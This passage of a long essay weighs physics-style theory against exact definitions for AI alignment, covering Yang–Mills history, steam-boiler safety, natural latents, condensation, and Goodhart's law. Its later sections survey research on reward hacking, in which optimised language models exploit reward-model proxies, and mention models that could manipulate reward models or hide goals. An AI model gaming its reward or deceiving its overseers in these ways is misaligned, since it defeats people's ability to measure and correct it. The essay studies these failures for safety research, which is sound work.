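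In January 2025 Vaintrob criticised several theoretical projects he had looked at, in areas close to academic fields he knew. He wrote that at best they were a pretext for scientists to get AI money for their own pet subjects, and at worst they were strings of fashionable terms with no content, funded because none of the funders knew enough to notice. He added that good theorists make a related mistake when they have some early success and then keep extending one elegant programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas. He was just as critical of people who dismiss an idea as too theoretical whenever they don't understand it.

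The warning applies to physicists at least as much as to anyone else. Greenspan and Vaintrob themselves note that many high-energy theorists like the idea of applying field theory to AI, and some of this enthusiasm is probably academic bias. Physics-style work has one protection, but only if the theorist makes a numerical prediction about a network. An experimenter can then check the prediction without understanding the theory behind it.

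### Seventy years of Yang–Mills theory

Physicists used one of their best theories for seventy years to reason reliably about things that nobody had properly defined. They can offer this as an answer to someone who wants exact definitions first and asks how such reasoning can be reliable.

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. They knew it had a serious flaw, because it implied the existence of particles with electric charge but no mass, which nobody had ever seen. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (DoNews, 2026) reports that Yang, at the age of 96, recalled two reasons for publishing it anyway. The first was that the theory was very beautiful. The second was that field theory still had no exact mathematical description and was full of infinities, yet renormalisation had made it very successful, so it might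 one day solve this problem too. Wolfgang Pauli had earlier reached a similar result but decided not to publish it because of the massless particles.

Yang's bet proved right. Physicists later found that another field gives mass to some of the particles, and that others never appear on their own. In 1973 David Gross and others used renormalisation to show that the strong nuclear force gets weaker at short distances, so physicists could calculate high-energy collisions by adding small corrections to a simple starting point. For longer distances, they replaced space and time with a grid of points and used computer simulations. The theory accounts for most of the mass of ordinary matter. This mass comes from the motion and interaction of particles inside protons and neutrons, not from the particles' own masses (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*). In 2008 a simulation gave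 the proton's mass to within about 4%.

In all this time, nobody had proved that the theory exists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains that physicists had well-tested approximations, but no one had defined the full theory using axioms that provably made sense. Although this was the first step towards a million-dollar prize, few people worked on it because it seemed too hard and not very urgent.

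In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had asked Gross to review it, and he formed a committee of five. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced, since a computer could check the proof's validity. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

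The other half of the prize problem, proving the mass gap, was still open in late November. The mass gap means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Simulations have supported this for decades.

Physicists made successful predictions before any of these proofs existed, so the episode is strong evidence that a science can get very far without exact foundations. It also supports the other side in one respect. The committee spent weeks on the question Turing faced, whether a formal definition matches what people had meant all along. Decades of physics gave them a precise idea of what to check. If alignment researchers ever define "goal" exactly, they will have much less to compare the definition with.

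There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this precedent. First, Yang and Mills had equations from the start and lacked a proof that the equations made sense without the approximations, whereas nobody has comparable equations for deception. Second, the blog post mentions that the missing foundations normally make little difference, but that physicists would not have had a proof in a controversial corner case where only a proof would convince sceptics. This limit matters more for safety than it did for physics, because optimisation may steer an AI into such cases.

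### Steam engines and safety

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) uses the history of steam engines to argue that developers are unlikely to be able to make AI safe without physics-style theory. The talk describes how engineers of the early 1800s improved their engines by trial and error, without a theory of heat. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons select committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. There were also calls for long-term research, because engineers could see that higher pressures and temperatures gave better engines and that nobody would give these up. Over the following decades scientists developed thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases, and later a theory of the critical points at which systems change abruptly.

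Hoogland thinks AI is now at the 1817 stage, with guardrails as its safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities as its pressure tests. Developers know that more data and computing power improve performance overall, but they can't reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. He argues that as developers push systems into conditions nobody has seen before, practical measures will stop being enough and safety will depend on a deeper science.

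The history only partly supports this argument. The committee's recommendations were sensible, and none of them needed thermodynamics. Boilers also kept exploding after physicists had established the main laws of thermodynamics. Half a century later, in 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. American engineers responded with a detailed code for building and inspecting boilers. Better materials, rules and inspectors seem to have saved at least as many lives as thermodynamics did.

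Still, the engineers of 1817 knew that the dangerous quantity was pressure, and they could measure it and build a valve that opened when it got too high. Nobody knows which quantity inside a neural network AI developers should monitor. Simon and colleagues say that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and they hope that a theory will identify the relevant variables. The need to identify them is a better reason to want a science of AI than the explosions are. It also sets a clear test for the theory, which is whether it finds a measurable quantity that gives warning of dangerous behaviour.

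### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues expect scepticism, since theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without producing a general theory. They reply that the most interesting systems are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. In response to the objection that large language models are too complicated, they say that theories of small parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Some critics say the explanation lies in the data and not in the network, but Simon and colleagues think a theory of both is necessary.

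They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from human experts working with AI than from AI alone, and that people can't oversee AI systems without a theory they can follow. They wrote this six months before the Yang–Mills proof. The last answer has held up best because it doesn't depend on who discovers the theory.

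A reviewer on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, liked the paper but was not persuaded by its title. The reviewer thought it made a stronger case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer wrote that learning mechanics has so far mostly led to more learning mechanics, which explains facts that experimenters already knew. The main exception is the rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones, which researchers could have found by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had told the reviewer that the academic theories had not helped them with large language models.

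The reviewer also complained that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. This matters more for safety than a shortage of engineering applications does. Even an accurate theory of the loss can't be used to distinguish a network that obeys only authorised users from one that obeys anyone who asks.

Another reader, commenting on the same record, found the theory fairly impressive but took its failure to connect with the best models as a sign that theorists should study the data instead. The reader compared its successes to the finding that a firing neuron in the brain must set off one other neuron on average, because with fewer the activity dies out and with more a seizure follows. That finding is true and worth knowing, but it concerns how strong the signals are rather than what they mean.

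The reviewer replied that theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics, and it turned out to be even less relevant. The reviewer said that much simpler toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, had achieved more, since at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to do better. The other reader had argued that a network can generalise only if its training data and its later tasks share some structure. The reviewer agreed, but said that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner matters too.

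The reviewer was right about the record so far, but Simon and colleagues never promised a theory that would identify the algorithm a network uses. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the specific mechanisms inside trained networks. They compare their own field, learning mechanics, to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics could help interpretability researchers by establishing when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. To do that, theorists would have to know exactly what a feature is. One of the ten open problems Simon and colleagues list is whether features, circuits and mechanisms can have precise mathematical definitions.

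## Whether the needed concepts have exact definitions

Researchers on both sides would benefit from precise definitions of "feature", "goal" and "agent", but nobody knows whether such definitions exist. In 2018 Richard Ngo framed the problem by asking whether rationality is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness.

### Momentum or fitness

Momentum is mass times velocity. Physicists can prove things about it, such as that a collision leaves the total unchanged. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

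Ngo called the view that rationality and intelligence are like momentum "realism about rationality." He doubted it because human thinking is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to it that anyone has built. People predict each other fairly well by assuming consistent beliefs and goals, but Ngo wasn't sure that this would work for a much smarter agent. The method might go wrong only in extreme cases, as Newton's physics does, or it might be as unsuited to the task as a caveman's everyday intuitions are to reasoning about outer space.

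Fitness is a better basis for mathematics than the comparison suggests. Population geneticists estimate it from data and then calculate how a gene variant will spread. In the simplest model, if carriers of a variant leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, and the variant spreads from 1% of the population to half of it in about 460 generations. The calculation doesn't require a theory of why carriers leave more offspring.

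Abram Demski thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, which has an exact formula, but he didn't think this mattered much. Biologists have a theory of evolution without a formula for fitness, and he wanted something similar for agents. A critic replied that people can only build on concepts that give extremely precise predictions. For example, a programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath, because addition practically always works. Reasoning from a rough concept gets less reliable with every step, so a rough theory of rationality might be of little use for designing an AI system.

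Demski's counterexample was the theory of kin selection, which uses the concept of fitness to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. He also argued that high confidence in a system's safety need not come from accurate predictions. Security engineers rarely have an exact model of their attackers, so they look for an argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. This is a good reply, but it makes the choice of concepts more important, because nobody can be confident that a system has no hidden goals without knowing what counts as a hidden goal.

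The participants also disagreed about whether intelligence gets simpler as it improves. A defender of realism said that a theory of planets in general is simpler than a full description of the Earth, so the messiness of human brains doesn't rule out a neat theory of intelligence. An opponent suggested that better minds might be more complicated, as faster methods for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers are. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. A more complicated one takes about n^2.8, and the methods that take about n^2.4 are far more complicated still.

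Ngo later changed his mind and endorsed something very close to realism. But comparisons like these can't settle whether the needed concepts have exact definitions, and people's attempts to write those definitions are more informative.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to define the kind of concept that different observers can share. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations, although nobody observes it directly. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that accounts for everything the two sets have in common, but the latents may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever Bob's happens to be. She has this guarantee exactly when her latent, Λ, meets two conditions:

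- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** An observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Here H(Λ | X) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits that someone who has seen X still needs to specify Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature. Given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

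Here is a short argument for why Bob's latent must determine Alice's:

1. Fix Bob's latent at some value. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, because his latent accounts for everything they have in common.
2. Alice can compute Λ from X₁ or from X₂, and the two computations always give the same result.
3. The results are also independent, since one depends only on X₁ and the other only on X₂. If Λ could still take two different values, the computations would sometimes disagree, which contradicts step 2.
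4. So Λ has only one possible value for each value of Bob's latent.

No weaker conditions would be enough. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so if Alice's latent must be computable from whatever he chooses, it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they are the same concept in different notation.

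Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. Let ε_med be the KL divergence between the actual distribution and one that satisfies mediation exactly for Bob's latent. Let ε_red be the number of bits by which Alice's latent falls short of redundancy. Someone who knows Bob's latent then needs at most ε_med + 2ε_red more bits to specify Alice's.

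Their worked example is a coin whose bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. Alice's latent is whichever side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, unless the bias is close to a half, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about Alice's latent. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits, and the true figure is about 0.04 bits.

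Neither of these latents meets both conditions well. The majority fails mediation because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and it accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The bias fails redundancy because it has infinitely many decimal places, and no batch can determine them all. A looser form of redundancy requires only that a second batch add no information about the bias beyond what the first provides. The bias fails this too, because a second batch of equal size improves the estimate by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are. That half-bit becomes relatively unimportant as the batches get longer, because the information they share keeps growing.

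Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent approximately meets the looser conditions, another approximately meets the strict ones. They offered a bounty for a proof, spent most of four months on the problem, and announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). One step turned out to be invalid, and they couldn't repair it. A new proof appeared in August 2026. Their translation theorem didn't depend on this result, but they had expected nearly all their later work to build on it.

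Some data contain no natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ copies it nine times out of ten. The two are related, but there is nothing an observer could learn with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Even where natural latents exist, observers have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and on which words refer to which latents. Nobody has proposed a division that works for a concept like "human values".

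### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has proposed another definition of a concept, called condensation. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an analogy to an information desk, in which notebooks correspond to concepts. Clerks answer visitors' questions from the notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The best set of notebooks minimizes the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. For example, if fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting those equations in a separate notebook keeps a clerk who needs both subjects from fetching the same material twice.

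*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. A computer then randomly picks three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. If each word has its own notebook, each notebook holds 2 bits. Answering a question about the first two words then requires reading 4 bits, although the two words together contain only 3 bits of information, because both reveal the topic. If the topic has its own 1-bit notebook, tagged with all three words, each word's notebook shrinks to 1 bit and every question requires reading only the minimum number of bits. But if the topic notebook is tagged with only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to include the topic again, and the question about the first two words again requires reading 4 bits. A concept in this theory therefore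 includes what it is about as well as the information it contains.

Eisenstat proved that any two sets of notebooks that come close enough to the minimum must contain roughly the same concepts. Researchers have since shown that a natural latent can serve as the shared notebook in a condensation, and that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. This connection resembles the convergence of Church's and Turing's definitions, but it is weaker evidence because Eisenstat knew about Wentworth's work, had similar aims and used the same information theory.

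Demski acknowledges several problems with the theory. Some data have no good condensation, and the theory ignores how much computation is needed. The most serious problem is that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial, because the theorem is interesting only if the concepts come from the data and not from the rules of the information desk. If clerks could instead follow instructions that led them only to the text they needed, the most efficient system would be a separate compressed answer to every question, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests that penalizing storage as well might bring the shared concepts back.

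*Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls for less artificial examples and proposes some from physics, such as the sheet of magnets at the temperature where its magnetism disappears. Physicists can describe this system with different renormalisation schemes, and it is an open question what Eisenstat's theorem implies about how two such schemes are related.

Another example is a random walk, in which a coin flip determines whether each step goes up or down. Two good descriptions of the walk need not match concept for concept, but a few concepts from one roughly determine each concept in the other. If human and AI concepts were related this way, we could still translate between them, but the AI's model might have no single item that corresponds to "honesty".

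### Theories that don't quite fit together

Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will carry over into future theories, as Newtonian gravity carries over into general relativity. But Newton's theory treats gravity as a force, whereas general relativity replaces the force with curved spacetime. Their predictions also differ. Mercury's orbit rotates by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory can explain. The translation theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions, so a scientist would have to choose observations for which the difference is negligible.

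Phase transitions raise a similar difficulty. In standard statistical mechanics, theorists calculate the properties of a magnet by adding one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its atoms. A sum of finitely many smooth terms is also smooth, so in this theory a perfectly abrupt change can happen only in an infinite magnet. Some philosophers of physics, notably Robert Batterman, argue from cases like this that higher-level theories don't simply reduce to lower-level ones. If they are right about magnets, it may be unreasonable to expect an exact definition of "goal" in terms of a network's parameters.

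The argument still leaves room for exact definitions, because a definition can be exact even if real systems only come close to meeting it. An iron bar has so many atoms that no experimenter could distinguish its transition from an abrupt one, and physicists use the exact definition for infinite magnets to say what the bar approximates. Alignment researchers would need to know how close real systems come to meeting their definitions, and nobody has an estimate for goals.

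### How temperature got its definition

The history of temperature measurement suggests that researchers may not have to choose between defining first and measuring first. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could check a thermometer before knowing what temperature was. Thermometer makers assumed that a liquid expands evenly as it warms, but testing this seemed to require a thermometer that already worked.

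Makers marked their thermometers in freezing and boiling water and divided the space between the marks evenly, but thermometers filled with different liquids then gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. The boiling point also varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, so makers learned to put the thermometer in the steam instead.

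In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then looked for a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance. In the 1850s he settled on defining the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson and James Joule used experiments on expanding gases to estimate how far air thermometers departed from the definition. Good measurements had helped scientists reach a definition, which they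 then used to correct the measurements. Chang calls this epistemic iteration.

The exact definition of temperature also applies to states that no ordinary thermometer could measure. In statistical mechanics, 1/T, where T is temperature, is the rate at which a system's entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it can have) rises with its energy. In some systems entropy falls as energy rises, so their temperature is negative. Physicists produced such a state in the atomic nuclei of a crystal in 1951.

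This seems a more promising model for alignment than Turing's clerks. Researchers could start with several rough measures of deception, see which ones agree, and use those to judge proposed definitions. But unlike heat measured by a thermometer, a network may adapt to a measure of deception if its developers train it to score well.

### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

If separately trained networks learn the same concepts, there is more likely to be something definite to define. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who compared image networks with language models. They gave pictures to the image networks and matching captions to the language models, then checked whether pictures that were close together in an image network had captions that were close together in a language model. More capable language models matched the image networks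 better. But agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the apparent similarity depends heavily on the measure, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a network places "cat" and "dog" at positions 0 and 1 on a line, "hammer" and "saw" at 10 and 11, and "apple" and "pear" at 20 and 21. A second network swaps the positions of the animals and the tools but leaves the fruit in place. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure based on nearest neighbours gives perfect agreement, but the correlation between the two sets of positions is only 0.5. Both results are correct, and a researcher has to know what a concept is before deciding which one matters.

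Another possible explanation for the agreement is that the networks learn from much the same human photographs and writing. If so, the agreement would be weaker evidence for concepts that any intelligent system must use. This matters less for safety as long as developers keep training AI on human data, because the overlap would still help people understand these systems.

Kirchner has tried one of the proposed definitions on real networks, the largest of which was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. He extracted candidate features in three ways and calculated how well each set did as a condensation. The first method was a sparse autoencoder, which finds a large set of directions in a network's activity, only a few of which are active for any given input. The second was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The third used random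 directions as a control.

On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, with PCA second and random directions last. PCA did best when GPT-2 had to recognise a repeated word from a pool of 50. Each of the autoencoder's top features picked out a single word in that task, so it applied to about 2% of inputs, while PCA's features divided the whole pool into rough groups.

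Which method found the better "features" therefore depended on whether the concept was a yes-or-no fact or a choice among many options. The open problem that Simon and colleagues list has practical consequences, because an interpretability tool built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction may split one concept into dozens of pieces.

Kirchner points out that he has not tested Eisenstat's main claim, that any two representations with good enough scores contain the same concepts. He suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the results. A stronger test would use networks that differ in design and training data. If their concepts matched wherever the scores were good, and also predicted how the networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, sceptics would have a reason to expect exact definitions of more complicated concepts such as "goal".

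If researchers kept finding that good scores were impossible for the concepts that matter to safety, supporters of definition-finding should conclude that those concepts are more like fitness than momentum. They would have reason to change their minds even sooner if, before anyone had defined deception, experimenters found a measurable quantity that reliably predicted it.

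## Whether an approximation survives strong optimisation

Training can make a measure of deception, or any other approximation, less reliable. How much less depends on where the approximation's errors lie and how hard the optimiser searches for them.

### Small errors everywhere, or one large error

Wentworth, who wants formulations that survive optimisation, has no objection to an approximation that is good everywhere. Let u be the true value of an option, and let û be a proxy that never differs from u by more than ε. Call the option with the highest proxy score a, and the option with the highest true value b. Then:

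1. The proxy is at most ε too high at a, so u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε.
2. Option a has the highest proxy score, so û(a) ≥ û(b).
3. The proxy is at most ε too low at b, so û(b) ≥ u(b) − ε.

Together these give u(a) ≥ u(b) − 2ε. If the best option is worth 10 and ε is 0.1, the option with the highest proxy score is worth at least 9.8, however many options there are and however thorough the search. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, because the trouble comes from proxies that are accurate in familiar cases and very inaccurate in others.

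A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose there are a million options, each worth between 0 and 10, and a proxy that is exact on all but one of them. That option is worth nothing, but the proxy scores it at 100. The average error is only 0.0001, yet anyone who picks the highest-scoring of all million options will choose the worthless one. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random options has only a one in a thousand chance of choosing it.

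The number of options examined matters because it limits how much more likely the optimiser can make any one option. If no option becomes more than k times as likely as it would be under random choice, the average error over the optimiser's choices is at most k times the original average. Taking the best of 1,000 options keeps k at or below 1,000, so the average error is at most 0.1. Searching all million options allows k to reach a million, and the error can then be the full 100. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe to use as long as something limits how far the optimiser departs from ordinary behaviour.

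*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned measure of success might be exploitable if it were far too high along even one of its many dimensions. Since then, researchers using both styles of theory have studied this problem in the same systems, so it is a good place to compare the two.

### Fitting the rise and fall

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then optimise the language model for a high score from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, and with enough optimisation its scores keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

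Measuring whether an approximation survives strong optimisation takes many comparisons if humans are the judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

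They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

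If d is the square root of this divergence, two short formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain in the best-of-n formula rises to 2.5 at d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the responses are worse than with no optimisation. Reaching the peak would take about 200 billion responses to each prompt. The experiments stopped at n = 60,000, where d is 3.2, so any fall in them came from a proxy with a larger β relative to α than in this example. In the best-of-n formula the gain always reaches zero at twice the distance of the peak, and in the reinforcement learning formula at about 2.7 times.

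The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the height of the peak was predictable too. They varied less regularly with the amount of training data, and no formula fitted the proxy's own scores well.

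Developers commonly add a KL divergence penalty to the reward to stop the model from straying too far from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty only had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this depended on the training settings.

The formulas describe the fall in true reward but don't explain it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Their reason is that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not make the true reward fall. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real, so the true reward would lag behind the proxy but never go down.

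They also say where the formulas may fail. They advise caution in extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, because none of theirs could. Because the gold model is not a person, the experiments leave out any gap between what judges approve and what people want. The gold score is an average over many prompts, so it can be good even if a few responses are terrible.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This hints that the formula is universal, though a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves that rise and then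 fall.

### Deriving parts of the curve

Theorists have since used proofs to explain some features of these curves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for best-of-n and similar methods, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. If it rises and then falls, it won't rise again.

An invented example shows how a peak arises. Let u be the share of responses that the proxy scores below a given response, and let that response's true value be u − u⁹⁹. The proxy is then almost perfect for the bottom 95% of responses and badly wrong about the very top. When the proxy picks the best of n responses, the average true value of its pick is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99). This is 0.49 for a single response, 0.82 for the best of 10, 0.49 for the best of 100 and 0.09 for the best of 1,000. Someone who tested only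 up to n = 10 would see only improvement.

The missing rule for the amount of data arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain from optimisation is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

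where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is proportional to √K, which is d, so it accounts for the steady rise at the start of the best-of-n curve. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

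More data therefore raise the ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, the M part of the ceiling rises from 3.8σ for 600 comparisons to 5.2σ for 300,000. The theorem also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But log M accounted for 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better when the labels were exact. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

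The ideal proxy in the proof is the average true reward given all the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never does harm. Any fall comes from the difference between real reward models and this ideal, so the theorem doesn't explain it.

### Asking when a proxy is safe

Definition-finders started instead by asking when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed an exact answer in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

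In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

If the robot can also act at random, that proxy fails too. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and never cleaning the kitchen scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the attic 50% of the time and always cleaning the kitchen (0.6 against 0.5), but its true value is lower (0.6 against 1.5).

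Skalse and colleagues proved that if two rewards R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is constant, they rank all policies identically. Under these conditions, some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. Suppose R₁ rates a third policy as highly as following the best policy 60% of the time and the worst one otherwise, while R₂ rates it only as highly as following the best policy 40% of the time and the worst one otherwise. Following each of the two half the time is then worse than the third policy by R₁ but better by R₂, which makes the rewards hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the rankings are the same.

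The full theorem also covers policies that can't mix in this way, and it still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. In effect, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. No number of experiments could have established this. But the theorem doesn't show how much harm a particular proxy will do, or when.

Skalse and colleagues had a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies, finding that useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the requirement that the policies' patterns of behaviour don't all lie on one line. Without that requirement, the result fails for a set of just two policies, A and B. If A has the higher true reward, any proxy that doesn't score them equally either agrees completely with the true reward or ranks B higher,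 which makes it hackable. The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, and finds no counterpart to the hopeful result for such agents.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by applying the definition to only two policies, the optimised one and a reference, which is much closer to what a developer wants to know.

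Other researchers have studied what happens when a proxy leaves something out. In a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020, an optimiser with limited resources drives every feature that its proxy ignores to its lowest possible level. They gave a condition under which, they said, the true value must eventually fall. The philosopher Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the true value to fall.

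Suppose true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and resources limit them by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither below zero. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss from a start of 3 each, which totals 6, but a small gain from a start of 2 each, which totals 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases. The condition also excludes every true value that has a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's objections improve the definition without any experiment, as the five-and-ten problem improved the definition of "the best action", but they aren't evidence about whether real reward models behave like this mathematical model.

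### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether limiting KL divergence can make up for an imperfect reward model. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends on whether this error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

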